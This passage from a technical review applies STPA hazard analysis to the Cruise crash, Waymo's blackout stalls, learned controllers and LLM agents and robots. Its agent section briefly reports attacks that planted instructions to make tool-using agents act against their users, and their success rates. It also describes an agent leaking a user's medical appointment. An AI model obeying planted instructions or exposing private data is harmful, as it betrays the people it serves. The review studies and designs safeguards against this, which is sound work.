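CAST would trace the missing information further up the control structure. The remote staff described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise's incident team initially graded it as one. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but no employee received a notification until 6:28. At 3:45, an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and posted this to colleagues.

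More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day. In most of the meetings, Cruise's representatives played the video, or tried to over faulty internet connections, and did not mention it. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In a control structure, the California Department of Motor Vehicles sits above the company, and its strongest control action is to withdraw the permit for driverless cars. It did so on 24 October, citing the missing information. Cruise's managers had decided on 3 October to keep the fleet running, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

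### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems. Cruise said that with an update it had written, the car would have remained stationary in the October crash. In the filing, Cruise didn't specify whether the update locates impacts more accurately or just keeps the car stopped more often. Keeping the car stopped more often would make the gap in feedback less dangerous but wouldn't close it. Cruise also didn't mention a new sensor or a rule about waiting for remote staff.

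Cruise estimated that this defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash had happened after a little over five million miles. If such crashes occur at random, the chance of at least one within five million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower one. A single crash isn't enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

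Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and turn to driver assistance, according to the law firm Reyes Law. The federal road safety agency closed its preliminary evaluation the following month without further action.

### The San Francisco blackout

Staying still would have been the right response in the Cruise crash, but two years later robotaxis in the same city caused problems by doing so. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped before or in intersections.

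Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks for a "confirmation check" before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for checks came in a burst. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, quotes Waymo as admitting that the resulting backlog delayed some responses.

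SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis in its account of a March 2026 city hearing. Fortune put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so the figure may count some cars more than once. Someone had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

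A simple calculation shows how such a backlog can immobilize a fleet. Suppose that every request stops a car until somebody answers it. Once the staff are fully occupied, the number of cars waiting settles at

W = N − C × T

Here N is the number of cars, C the number of requests the staff can answer per minute, and T the number of minutes a car drives between requests. In an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, the staff can answer 80 requests a minute. If each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving, 200 cars are waiting at any moment, for two and a half minutes each. If each asks after every five minutes, 600 are waiting, for seven and a half minutes each. Doubling the frequency of requests triples the number of stationary cars in this example, even before any of them block the others. Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't calculate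 the real figures.

Lost cellular connections may have added to the staffing problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns about robotaxis losing contact with remote staff. Waymo's published explanation concerns slow answers rather than lost connections, but an observer on the street could not tell which had occurred.

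### A control structure for a fleet

Juan Pimentel and Gregory Guska, of the consultancy Omnex, took this outage as their starting point in *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), although they date it two days late. They presented the analysis at the same MIT workshop as Negri.

The analysis uses two control structures. In the first, a fleet operator directs one remote operator, who supervises the software of one car. The car observes the intersection and depends on the wireless network and the power grid. In the second, N cars and M remote operators share a wireless network, which the cars can also use to communicate with one another. In both, the traffic lights, pedestrians and other companies' vehicles form a separate block that the fleet can monitor but not control.

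The second structure fits the blackout. A diagram with one car and one operator can include a late answer, but it can't show a thousand cars competing for the same staff or robotaxis blocking each other. Stanford CIS saw such blocking in pictures from that Saturday and argued that clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

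Pimentel and Guska list four losses: congestion at intersections, blocked emergency responders, crashes, and collisions with pedestrians. The first of their two UCAs is "timid driving behavior" by the car's software. In the second, a remote operator gives incorrect advice, such as that a light is green when it is red. They add three "inadequate control actions", in which the operator gives wrong advice about the status, nature or location of vehicles at the intersection.

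None of the operators' actions on this list is a late or missing answer, although Waymo's account of the blackout is mainly about late ones. The loss scenarios do include operator overload, slow communication and a wireless outage, but the analysis has no UCA for them to explain. "Timid driving" also names neither a command nor a context. In the usual form, two UCAs could be:

- The car's software does not provide the command to proceed when the signal is dark, the car has the right of way and the intersection is clear.
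- The remote operator provides the go-ahead several minutes late while the car is blocking an intersection.

Possible causes of the second, and of the related case in which no go-ahead takes effect at all, fall into several of Thomas's classes. If a request is stuck in a queue, the cause is in class 2, because the operator does not yet know that the car is waiting. If the operator answers but the network loses the message, the cause is in class 3. If the car receives the message but can't move, the cause is in class 4. This last case has also occurred, at least in part. Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. More remote staff would shorten the queue but would not fix a network failure or an empty battery.

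### Two proposed extensions

Pimentel and Guska also propose two changes to STAMP. The first, which includes the "inadequate" control actions, extends STPA from safety to performance and availability. This extension may be unnecessary because congestion is already the first loss on their list, so a command that leads to it can be an ordinary unsafe control action. A separate label might still help a team rank its work, provided the team classes a blocked ambulance as a safety problem.

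Pimentel and Guska's second proposal makes visual monitoring a separate feedback channel. Direct monitoring uses the car's cameras, and in remote monitoring an operator watches the images from those cameras. Ordinary STPA diagrams can include both as feedback arrows, but Pimentel and Guska also label each connection as visual, wireless, electrical or part of the power grid. These labels are useful because they help an analyst see that the operator's view of the intersection depends on the wireless network. That network may fail in the same blackout as the traffic lights, so the car could lose contact with the operator when it needs advice.

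For such cases they require fallback rules for when an expected answer does not arrive, and they envision protocols for the cars to negotiate their way through an intersection together. They have not yet specified the rules or the protocols, and they report no simulation or trial.

During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. It then began a software update to give the cars more context about regional outages. If the update lets cars handle more crossings on their own, T in the formula rises and the queue shrinks, but the cars also depend more on their own process models. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police may well direct traffic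 at an intersection when its lights fail, and a car that treats it as a four-way stop is then following the wrong rule.

### Waiting for an answer

The decisive failure in the Cruise crash was inside the vehicle, between the sensors and the software that chose the response. During the blackout, according to Waymo, the channel between the cars and the people supervising them failed. Making the car wait for a person is the obvious fix for the Cruise failure, but it adds to the load on that channel.

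In normal traffic the extra load would be tiny, because collisions are rare and independent. A blackout makes many cars send requests at the same time, and an earthquake could do so while also causing collisions. A time limit on waiting would prevent endless stalls, but the car would then need a default action for when the limit expires. A car that may have someone underneath it should stay still until it gets an answer, while a car stopped in an intersection at a dark signal should usually move on if it can see that the way ahead is clear. The software can apply the right default only if its process model records why the car stopped.

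## Analysing driving and flying systems that are one trained network

Many newer driving systems lack the separate programs that let investigators trace the Cruise car's errors. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes end-to-end driving as mapping raw sensor data directly to control commands. A network learns this mapping by imitating recorded driving or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and a training program adjusts it to earn more reward.

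This makes step four of STPA difficult, because the analyst has to explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives an example for conventional software. An uncrewed aircraft aborts its landing although it has too little fuel for another attempt. It has measured a strong sideslip at altitude but has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so its process model shows the crosswind as too strong. Its control algorithm aborts any landing in a strong crosswind. Each part of this explanation suggests a different repair. Engineers could measure the wind on the ground, stop using sideslip at altitude as a substitute for it, or make the abort rule account for fuel.

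With a trained network, the analyst can still list the sensors but can't look up the process model or the rule. The commands are harder to analyze too, because a network may output a steering angle many times a second, and no single output means "abort the landing". Testers also have difficulty examining the network's internals. In a survey for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 65% of respondents who test end-to-end driving systems used black-box tests, which check only overall behavior. Half used grey-box tests, which include some internal signals, and none used white-box tests, which need full access to the network's workings.

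### One box with safeguards around it

An analyst can avoid the problem by drawing the whole network as a single controller and examining what surrounds it. The US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron did this before a July 2023 flight test in which networks trained in simulation flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. The networks commanded roll rate, throttle and load factor (the g-force of a turn or pull-up). The analysts assumed that the network "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards would be enough.

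Bowers and Thomas report three problems. First, the command limiters kept each command between a minimum and a maximum but did not check combinations of commands. The limiters also kept no history, so they would let through a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Second, the mechanism that switched the network off at certain speeds and altitudes had limits that were hard to change, so testers could try it out only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. Third, the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the network was not in control.

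None of these findings required knowledge of the network's internals, and the last is a clear case of missing feedback. The sessions took eleven days, including training. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to address some of the problems through test procedures, and Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design.

A better limiter can solve part of the first problem. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analyzed a proposed flight test in which a learned autopilot would bring one aircraft into formation with another. A separate safety filter would check each command from the network and replace it if necessary:

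u_act = argmin ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

u_des is the network's command, u_act is the command that the aircraft receives, x is the aircraft's state, and each BC_i is a safety condition. The filter passes on a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that meets all the conditions. The conditions have to keep the aircraft out of states from which no available command could prevent a collision. A minimum distance alone would not do this, because an aircraft can be at a permitted distance but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

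This filter accounts for combinations of commands, which the limiters on the XQ-58A did not. But it covers only collisions and the edge of the permitted airspace, while Hobbs and colleagues list six hazards. It also needs correct positions. A loss of GPS, which Hobbs and colleagues list as a possible cause of lost separation, could mislead the network and the filter at the same time. A monitor of the flight limits and a human safety pilot would add protection.

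Analyses of this kind can show whether the surrounding system would keep a dangerous command from causing harm, but not why the network would give one or how to train a network that gives fewer. Three extensions of STPA are meant to address these questions.

### DeepSTPA and the developers' control loop

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All but two modeled only the system in operation, and none examined the inside of a component. The paper's own method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops to the control structure for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. It also divides the network into its layers.

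The demonstration uses an automatic emergency brake that learns by reinforcement. The brake has a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward for each available action, called the Q-value, and normally selects the action with the highest estimate. Because the brake learns from simulated driving, the first stage is preparing an environment instead of a dataset. The developer writes the driving scenarios and the reward function, which sets how many points the network gains or loses for each outcome. In the next stage, the developer chooses the network's architecture and training settings. The network is then evaluated in simulation or on real roads before it goes into the car.

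The first UCA on their list is "Incomplete reward function design". An ordinary control loop for the brake contains sensors, a controller and actuators, but not the developer who writes the reward function, whose error can still hurt someone. For example, if the developer penalises only collisions with obstacles ahead, the network could learn to brake hard at the slightest doubt, and the vehicle behind could hit the car.

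A reward function is an unusual command because it controls a network in training rather than a machine. STPA allows this. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) gives Google Maps as an application in which the controlled process is pure data. The developer's loop also has a feedback channel, the evaluation results. If no test scenario includes a car close behind, the developer cannot learn about the needless braking, and an analyst can record this as missing feedback.

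The entry itself is less useful because it has no context. In STPA's usual form, it might read "Developer provides a reward function with no penalty for needless braking when the car will drive in dense traffic", which an engineer can invert into a requirement and test.

A deeper problem is that some of the UCAs for the network's layers are not commands. One is that the kernel or stride in a convolutional layer is too large, so the layer extracts too little information from the image. The developer fixes the kernel size before training. Another is a gap between the estimated and the true highest Q-value, which is an estimation error that could cause an unsafe command. To address the gap, Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data, a balance between exploration and exploitation, replay of past experience, and extra reward signals. This is standard advice for training almost any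 such network, and their control diagram already includes the replay of past experience.

The diagram does suggest a more specific danger, which they don't discuss. They describe the deployed network's output layer as selecting actions according to the exploration policy. The policy they recommend, ε-greedy, selects a random action a small fraction of the time. This helps a network learn in simulation, but a car that still followed the policy on the road would sometimes brake, or fail to brake, at random. "Developer deploys the network with exploration switched on" would be a sound UCA.

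Qi and colleagues rate ordinary STPA as finding hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively". These are their own ratings, and the ordinary analysis they used for comparison was another team's study of a generic braking system. An analyst using ordinary STPA could also find the reward function in step four, by asking why the brake gives a wrong command and identifying the reward function as the source of a flawed control algorithm. DeepSTPA's advantage is that it examines the developer's decision directly, together with the feedback the developer needs, before anyone has identified a wrong command.

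### UniSTPA and the parts of a driving network

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a car that drives itself on highways and alerts a person to take over when necessary. It distinguishes two kinds of end-to-end system. In a monolithic system, a single model does everything from perception to control. A modular system has separate parts with explicit interfaces, but the parts are trained together. UniSTPA covers only modular systems, which are easier to analyse than monolithic ones.

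The control structure has five stages, from information gathering to deployment. The training stage shows the network as three parts: perception, navigation, and a combined part for prediction and planning. A simulator receives the car's actions and returns the new state of the road. In the verification stage, an evaluator scores planned trajectories and a validator can reject them.

The six hazards could apply to any self-driving car: the car fails to keep its position in the lane, gets too close to other road users, follows an unreasonable trajectory, drives in conditions it was not designed for, responds wrongly to traffic signals, or fails to hand over control safely when the system degrades. The new material is in the 14 sample UCAs, 11 of which arise before the car is on the road. The table shows one UCA from each stage, with one of its causes and the matching requirement.

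| Stage | UCA | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Scenarios omit weaving traffic at highway ramps | Developers overlook regional differences in ramp design | Build a scenario library from several regions |
| Data preparation | Processing does not resolve conflicts between sensors at high speed | The software gives priority to one sensor when it should not | Keep estimating how reliable each sensor is |
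| Training | The network predicts other cars' lane changes badly | Delays between its parts make predictions out of date | Share information between the parts with little delay |
| Verification | The validator misses conflicts in dense, fast traffic | The test library lacks such traffic | Build a library for it, with criteria for coverage |
| Deployment | The car does not prompt the driver when it leaves its design conditions | The monitor is not sensitive to sudden changes | Monitor those conditions more sensitively |

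Most of these requirements just state the opposite of the cause. They would help a team write a checklist, but an engineer would still have to decide how much delay is acceptable and how many regions are enough.

Dividing the network into parts also produces fewer commands than it may appear to, because perception only passes information to planning. In STPA, perception therefore belongs to the feedback path, and a failure to detect a piece of debris is a class 2 cause of a bad command from planning. But Kou and colleagues list poor detection of debris as a UCA of "perception module training", which leaves it unclear whether the source of the UCA is the developer or the network.

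Separate perception and planning parts help an investigator, who can compare the perception output with what was on the road. This works only if the planning part uses that output. Parts that train together might learn to exchange information in ways that the labels on the system diagram don't describe, and in some driving models the written reasoning does not control the braking.

Kou and colleagues also design three monitors that check the car's motion, perception and planned trajectory. Depending on the danger, the car can ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, switch to another function or shut the system down. In a monolithic network, the motion monitor would still work, but the other two would have no intermediate output to check.

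Kou and colleagues write that the case study validates UniSTPA, but they report no test of the analysis in simulation, on the road or against a past accident. They also write that traditional STPA would have missed most of their UCAs, although they did not carry out a traditional analysis of the same car.

Another option is to divide the driving task and leave the network whole. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, use three levels of decision for a highway pilot. Strategic decisions set the goal of the trip, tactical ones select maneuvers, and operational ones control steering and speed. Their system has separate components, but an analyst could use the same levels for a single network. However, the levels do not appear in the paper's ten printed UCAs, where they should have been useful. In all ten, the source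 is the whole driving system and the command is its steering or speed control. An analyst might have little choice but to write UCAs this way for a network that outputs only steering and speed.

### RL-STPA and the phases of a flight

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, start with a system that is a single trained network. They argue that an analyst can't isolate the decision behind each of the network's commands, and that examining every combination of state and action at once would take too much computing. They therefore divide the mission into phases instead of using a control diagram. The network still learns the whole mission, but the analyst tests it one phase at a time.

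The example is a simulated delivery drone in a forest, modeled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadrotor. It carries lidar, GPS and motion sensors. It may fly at up to 15 metres a second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must deliver its package within 0.5 metres of the target. If it comes too close to an obstacle, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision. The three hazards are insufficient separation (H-1), failure to reach the destination (H-2), and failure to recover from an excessive maneuver (H-3).

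The network trained for 20 million time steps. From successful flights, the researchers identified three subtasks:

1. takeoff and flight from point to point
2. obstacle avoidance
3. descent and landing

They then vary the conditions step by step to find out where the network fails. Their general method sets these ranges:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation of 0 to 0.5; 0 to 50% of the view blocked; a delay of 0 to 5 frames |
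| Actuators | A lag of 0 to 5 time steps; the same range of noise |
| Surroundings | Wind of 0 to 40 miles an hour (about 18 metres a second); fog density of 0 to 1; moving obstacles |

The published results cover only wind and the number of trees, and only the second subtask. In each test, the drone starts a fixed distance from an obstacle and must reach the same distance on the other side.

| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
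|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these results that the drone is safe to deploy if the obstacles do not vary in size and the wind is no stronger than 4.5 metres a second, but they ran too few flights to support this. They ran 20 flights in each condition for which they show flight paths, and the percentages suggest that they also ran 20 in each of the others. One failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

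The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in the calm baseline. That is hazard H-1, in the condition with a 100% success rate. The flights counted as successes because the drone got past the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues do have a formula that would register the problem:

Penalty = −5 × (d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh

Here d_thresh is the required separation and d_lidar is the measured distance. The penalty is −1 at 0.2 metres from a tree and −5 at contact. But the results table gives only success rates, so a reader can't tell how close the drone came to trees or how often it came close.

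The paper attributes most of the failures to avoidance maneuvers that were too weak or, in wind, sometimes too strong. Its remedy is three million more training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. It leaves the results of this retraining to future work.

### Whether RL-STPA is still an analysis of control

Senczyszyn and colleagues write that they find loss scenarios by experiment rather than by analyzing the control structure. RL-STPA keeps STPA's first step and its table of four types of UCA, but the rest is systematic testing.

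The effect is clearest in the unsafe control actions (UCAs). "Obstacle avoidance" is the analysts' name for a stretch of flight, and the network never issues it as a command. Analysts can tell whether the network "provided" it only by checking how close the drone came to the tree. UCA-4, that the network does not avoid obstacles strongly enough to keep a safe distance, restates hazard H-1 without explaining it. It is also listed under commands that stop too soon or last too long, although the *STPA Handbook* treats a command of the wrong strength as a case of providing an unsafe command.

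None of the drone's listed sensors measures wind directly, so the network has to infer the wind from the drone's movements. The tests don't show whether it can do this well enough, a question that an ordinary control diagram would have raised. If it can't, the cause is missing feedback, and a wind sensor might help more than further training. At 18 metres a second, the wind is also faster than the drone is allowed to fly, so some of the crashes or failures in that wind may have been impossible for any controller to prevent.

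Calling a method STPA has practical consequences because some government bodies and companies now require STPA. The SAE standard sets out what a team must do to claim it has performed an STPA. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government project against that standard. The team had used STPA's vocabulary, but 57 of the 70 items scored zero. Nobody appears to have audited RL-STPA this way, but it would presumably lose points for omitting the control structure.

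RL-STPA's tests showed that this drone copes with a light wind but fails about half the time at 9 metres a second, which STPA's control diagrams could not have shown. But the phases it tests come from successful flights, so they leave out anything that happens only when a flight goes wrong. For example, recovery from an excessive maneuver is one of the three hazards but has no phase of its own. Testing each phase from a fixed starting point can also miss problems at the transitions, such as a drone reaching the first tree too fast.

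### Applying these methods to a robot's skills

A robot's skill for picking up a cup is often a single trained network too, and many such skills learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. For these, an analyst using DeepSTPA would examine the recordings instead of the reward function. If every demonstration ends with the cup securely in the gripper, the network has no examples of what to do when the cup slips. The developer will notice this gap only if the evaluation includes wet or heavy cups.

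UniSTPA would help if the skill produced a readable intermediate output, such as an estimate of the cup's position, but many skills do not. With that estimate, an engineer could check whether a failed grasp began with a wrong position.

RL-STPA is the easiest to transfer, because a skill divides naturally into reaching, closing the gripper, lifting and carrying. A team could vary the lighting, the weight of the cup and the camera delay, and record where the skill begins to fail. The planner could use those limits to decide whether to call the skill, if it could detect the current conditions. The team would also have to measure the hazard itself, such as the force on a person's hand, because a skill can deliver the cup and still hurt somebody.

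None of this would give the planner feedback, during the task, on whether the cup is in the gripper. The most relevant precedent is the simplest analysis, in which Bowers and Thomas treated the network as a single component and found that the remote pilot couldn't tell whether the network was flying the aircraft. For a robot, the corresponding questions are whether the planner can determine that a skill is still running, why it stopped, and whether it achieved anything.

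## Published hazard analyses of language-model controllers

Nobody appears to have published a full STPA of a robot in which a language-model planner calls separate skills. Negri applied all four steps of STPA to a robot, but that robot has no language model. The closest published analyses either cover software with no physical body, or cover robots and cars without starting from a control structure.

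STPA of language-model software goes back at least to January 2024. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, analyzed a system that answers questions about military planning orders. The language model is the source of four of the 17 unsafe control actions (UCAs), such as "LLM provides response too late". These entries have no context, so a developer can't tell from them how late is too late, but they were still useful for comparison with existing tests. Schulker found that research on language models didn't help measure information security risks, such as the model revealing private information.

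Later papers differ in what they treat as the control action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies all four steps to an assistant that recommends trails, but the control action it analyzes is data scientists changing the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has a full table of unsafe control actions for a software agent that can run shell commands. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the language model is one of five controllers inside a tool that performs hazard analysis.

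### A calendar agent with three tools

An agent that chooses software tools has much in common with a planner that chooses skills. Each tool call is a named command, and the model receives its result before making the next choice. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies parts of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email.

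In the paper's example, a user who already has a noon meeting with a colleague books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time. The agent offers to move the meeting and, when the user agrees, emails the colleagues about the change. The email reveals the medical appointment, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works as designed.

To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues list the people affected and what each one values, then define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely notice, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. They then identify the behavior that could cause each loss and write a requirement against it. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees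 about any change.

A language model may or may not follow a requirement written in English. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate the two requirements into rules that a separate program could check at every tool call:

- All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain information that is private to its recipient.
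- One email to every attendee must directly follow each update of an event.

The first rule is about information flow, and the second is about the order of calls. Doshi and colleagues don't write UCAs, but each rule corresponds to one. The first prevents "Agent provides an email when the text contains details private to the recipient", and the second prevents "Agent does not provide an email after changing an event".

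Doshi and colleagues skipped the control structure and the table of unsafe control actions (UCAs), which left gaps in their two requirements. They mention that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but neither requirement covers this. An analyst who applied the four types of UCA to the update command would have found this hazard almost immediately. An analyst who drew a control diagram would also have asked about feedback, because an email that bounces still satisfies the second requirement.

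The checking program could block a call, require one, allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. Rules that use these responses can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as one cautious policy, blocking all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. An agent that had to list the events to find the clash could then never send the notices that the second rule requires.

The rules also depend on labels, because the program can block private data only if something has marked it as private. Doshi and colleagues propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, under which every tool would need labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. For a robot, the equivalent labels would be properties such as "hot" or "sharp". Unlike a calendar, which can store a privacy label with each event,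 a robot often has to work out from a camera image whether a pan is hot.

The idea has so far been tested only in Alloy, a language for logical models whose analyzer searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyzer quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Harmless sequences remained possible under the rules. This shows that the rules work within the model if the labels are correct. The program that would intercept real tool calls was left for future work.

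Other researchers have since built programs of this kind. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into checks on tool calls and tests them with live agents in four settings, using planted instructions meant to make the agent do something its user had not asked for. Without the checks, between 7% and 70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the setting. With three or four rules per setting, the rates fell to between 0% and 3.6%. Five attacks still succeeded in one setting. Four needed only a text reply from the agent, so there was no tool call to block. The fifth created a calendar entry that another compilation of the same policy would have blocked.

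*Environment Steering* (2026) checks where the data in a call came from. For example, a product the agent puts in a shopping cart must come from the matching line of the user's order history, and a valid product number isn't enough. If a call fails the check, the program can block the call or prompt the agent to try again.

These results show that enforcement is practical for software agents. They don't test the derivation of rules from losses, because *NOMOS* uses policies its developers wrote, and *Environment Steering* uses rules that a language model proposed and people checked.

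### Screening commands before a robot moves

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which begins with the user's instruction to the robot. A language model examines the instruction at three levels: on its own, in its surroundings, and for the particular user. At each level it checks for four kinds of hazard, for a total of 12 questions. The four kinds, adapted from ISO safety standards, are physical injury or damage, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences that remain after the task.

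One sample command is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". At the first level, the model can identify the risk of scalding. At the second, it can add the toys on the floor, if the scene description includes them. At the third, it may have no information about the daughter's age, and it is instructed to report such unknowns rather than assume they are harmless.

A conventional program then makes the decision, using a library of human-written hazard templates. It rejects the command if a severe hazard is impossible to prevent. It defers if it lacks critical information, if the model is uncertain about a critical hazard, or if a hazard matches no template. In the last case, the user has to add a template before the task can go ahead. If none of these conditions applies, the program authorizes the command.

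Each authorized command gets a contract made up of **invariants**, which must be true throughout the task, **guards**, which must be true before particular actions, and **abort conditions**, which stop the robot. SafeGate checks the planner's steps against the contract in a symbolic simulation, then again before and after each action on the robot. A guard is close to an inverted UCA in STPA, since it specifies a command and the context in which the robot may not carry it out.

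Obi and colleagues tested the screening on their own benchmark of 230 commands. The table compares SafeGate with two language models used alone and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands or plans against constraints.

| System | Safe commands approved | Unsafe commands approved | Ambiguous commands on which it deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
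| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate itself runs on GPT-4o, so its structure helped it approve harmless commands. Both models are old, and newer ones might be less cautious without that structure. None of the 100 unsafe commands was approved, which is compatible with a true approval rate of up to about 3%.

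SafeGate's results on ambiguous commands, in the last column, are less favorable. Obi and colleagues say the correct response to these commands is to ask for more information. SafeGate did this for 13 of 46 and approved or rejected the other 33, but they don't report how many it approved. (The percentages are consistent with 46 ambiguous commands, which would make 229 commands in total.) The 97.1% overall accuracy they report for SafeGate excludes the ambiguous commands. They concede that deferral needs more work.

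The numbers also cover only the screening. In a further test with 30 simulated household scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate blocked every command, so no contract took effect. The contracts ran only in trials on a real robot, which Obi and colleagues describe without numerical results.

An STPA would probably have exposed two weaknesses in SafeGate's contracts. SafeGate checks them only between actions, so if a child reaches towards the cup while the arm is moving, the monitor may not detect it until the movement ends. Its only response to a violation is also to halt the robot, which can't supply a missing command, such as one to turn off a stove, and can itself be dangerous.

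### Requirements from free text

The hazard in the main example of *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a sudden stop. A robot is carrying hot soup near a child who is playing. The child darts sideways, the robot makes an emergency stop to avoid a collision, and the soup spills and scalds the child.

ARGOS generates such scenarios from an instruction. It looks up the important words, such as "child" and "delivery", in a rule base written by experts. The entry for a child specifies a height of 80 to 120 centimetres and a sideways acceleration of more than 2 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds. A language model then identifies how up to three of these factors could combine to cause harm. In a second stage, ARGOS uses safety standards and the robot's specification to write requirements. For the soup, the requirement limits how hard the robot may brake, "prioritizing controlled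 braking over instantaneous stopping".

This requirement reduces one risk but increases another. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 31 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and 63 centimetres if it brakes at half that rate. The robot would also have to drive more slowly whenever it carried soup near a child.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. Three reviewers scored a sample of 108 without knowing which method had produced each one. For uncovering rare risks, they gave ARGOS 7.26 out of 10 and the same language model without the rule base 6.43. A second language model, acting as judge, gave 8.56 and 6.24, a much larger gap. Only this second model scored the finished requirements. None of the scores accounts for hazards that ARGOS missed, because counting those would require an independent list of hazards.

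Chen and colleagues built ARGOS because they argue that older hazard analysis methods don't suit robots that accept free text. Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA), which is common in the car industry, starts with a list of the machine's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". Analysts then consider how each function could go wrong in each situation. A robot that accepts free text has no such list, because each new sentence can define a new task. The danger also depends on combinations of objects, people and surroundings, which are too numerous for experts to list. Tools that use language models to fill in HARA tables have the same problem if they also start from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues direct most of this argument at HARA, but they name STPA as one of the manual methods it affects.

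### What STPA can answer

STPA needs a list of the planner's commands rather than of the sentences people might say to it, and a planner that calls skills may have only a few commands. For example, "Take Grandma her tea" and "bring the soup upstairs" both become picking up, carrying and handing over. An analyst can apply the four types of unsafe control action to each skill and describe the dangerous contexts in general terms, such as "Planner provides *hand over* when the object is hot enough to burn and the recipient is not ready to grip it". That entry covers tea and soup, as well as hot objects the analyst didn't think of, such as a baking tray.

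The contexts still multiply. With S skills, four types of UCA and m conditions that are each either true or false, the number of combinations is

N = 4 × S × 2^m

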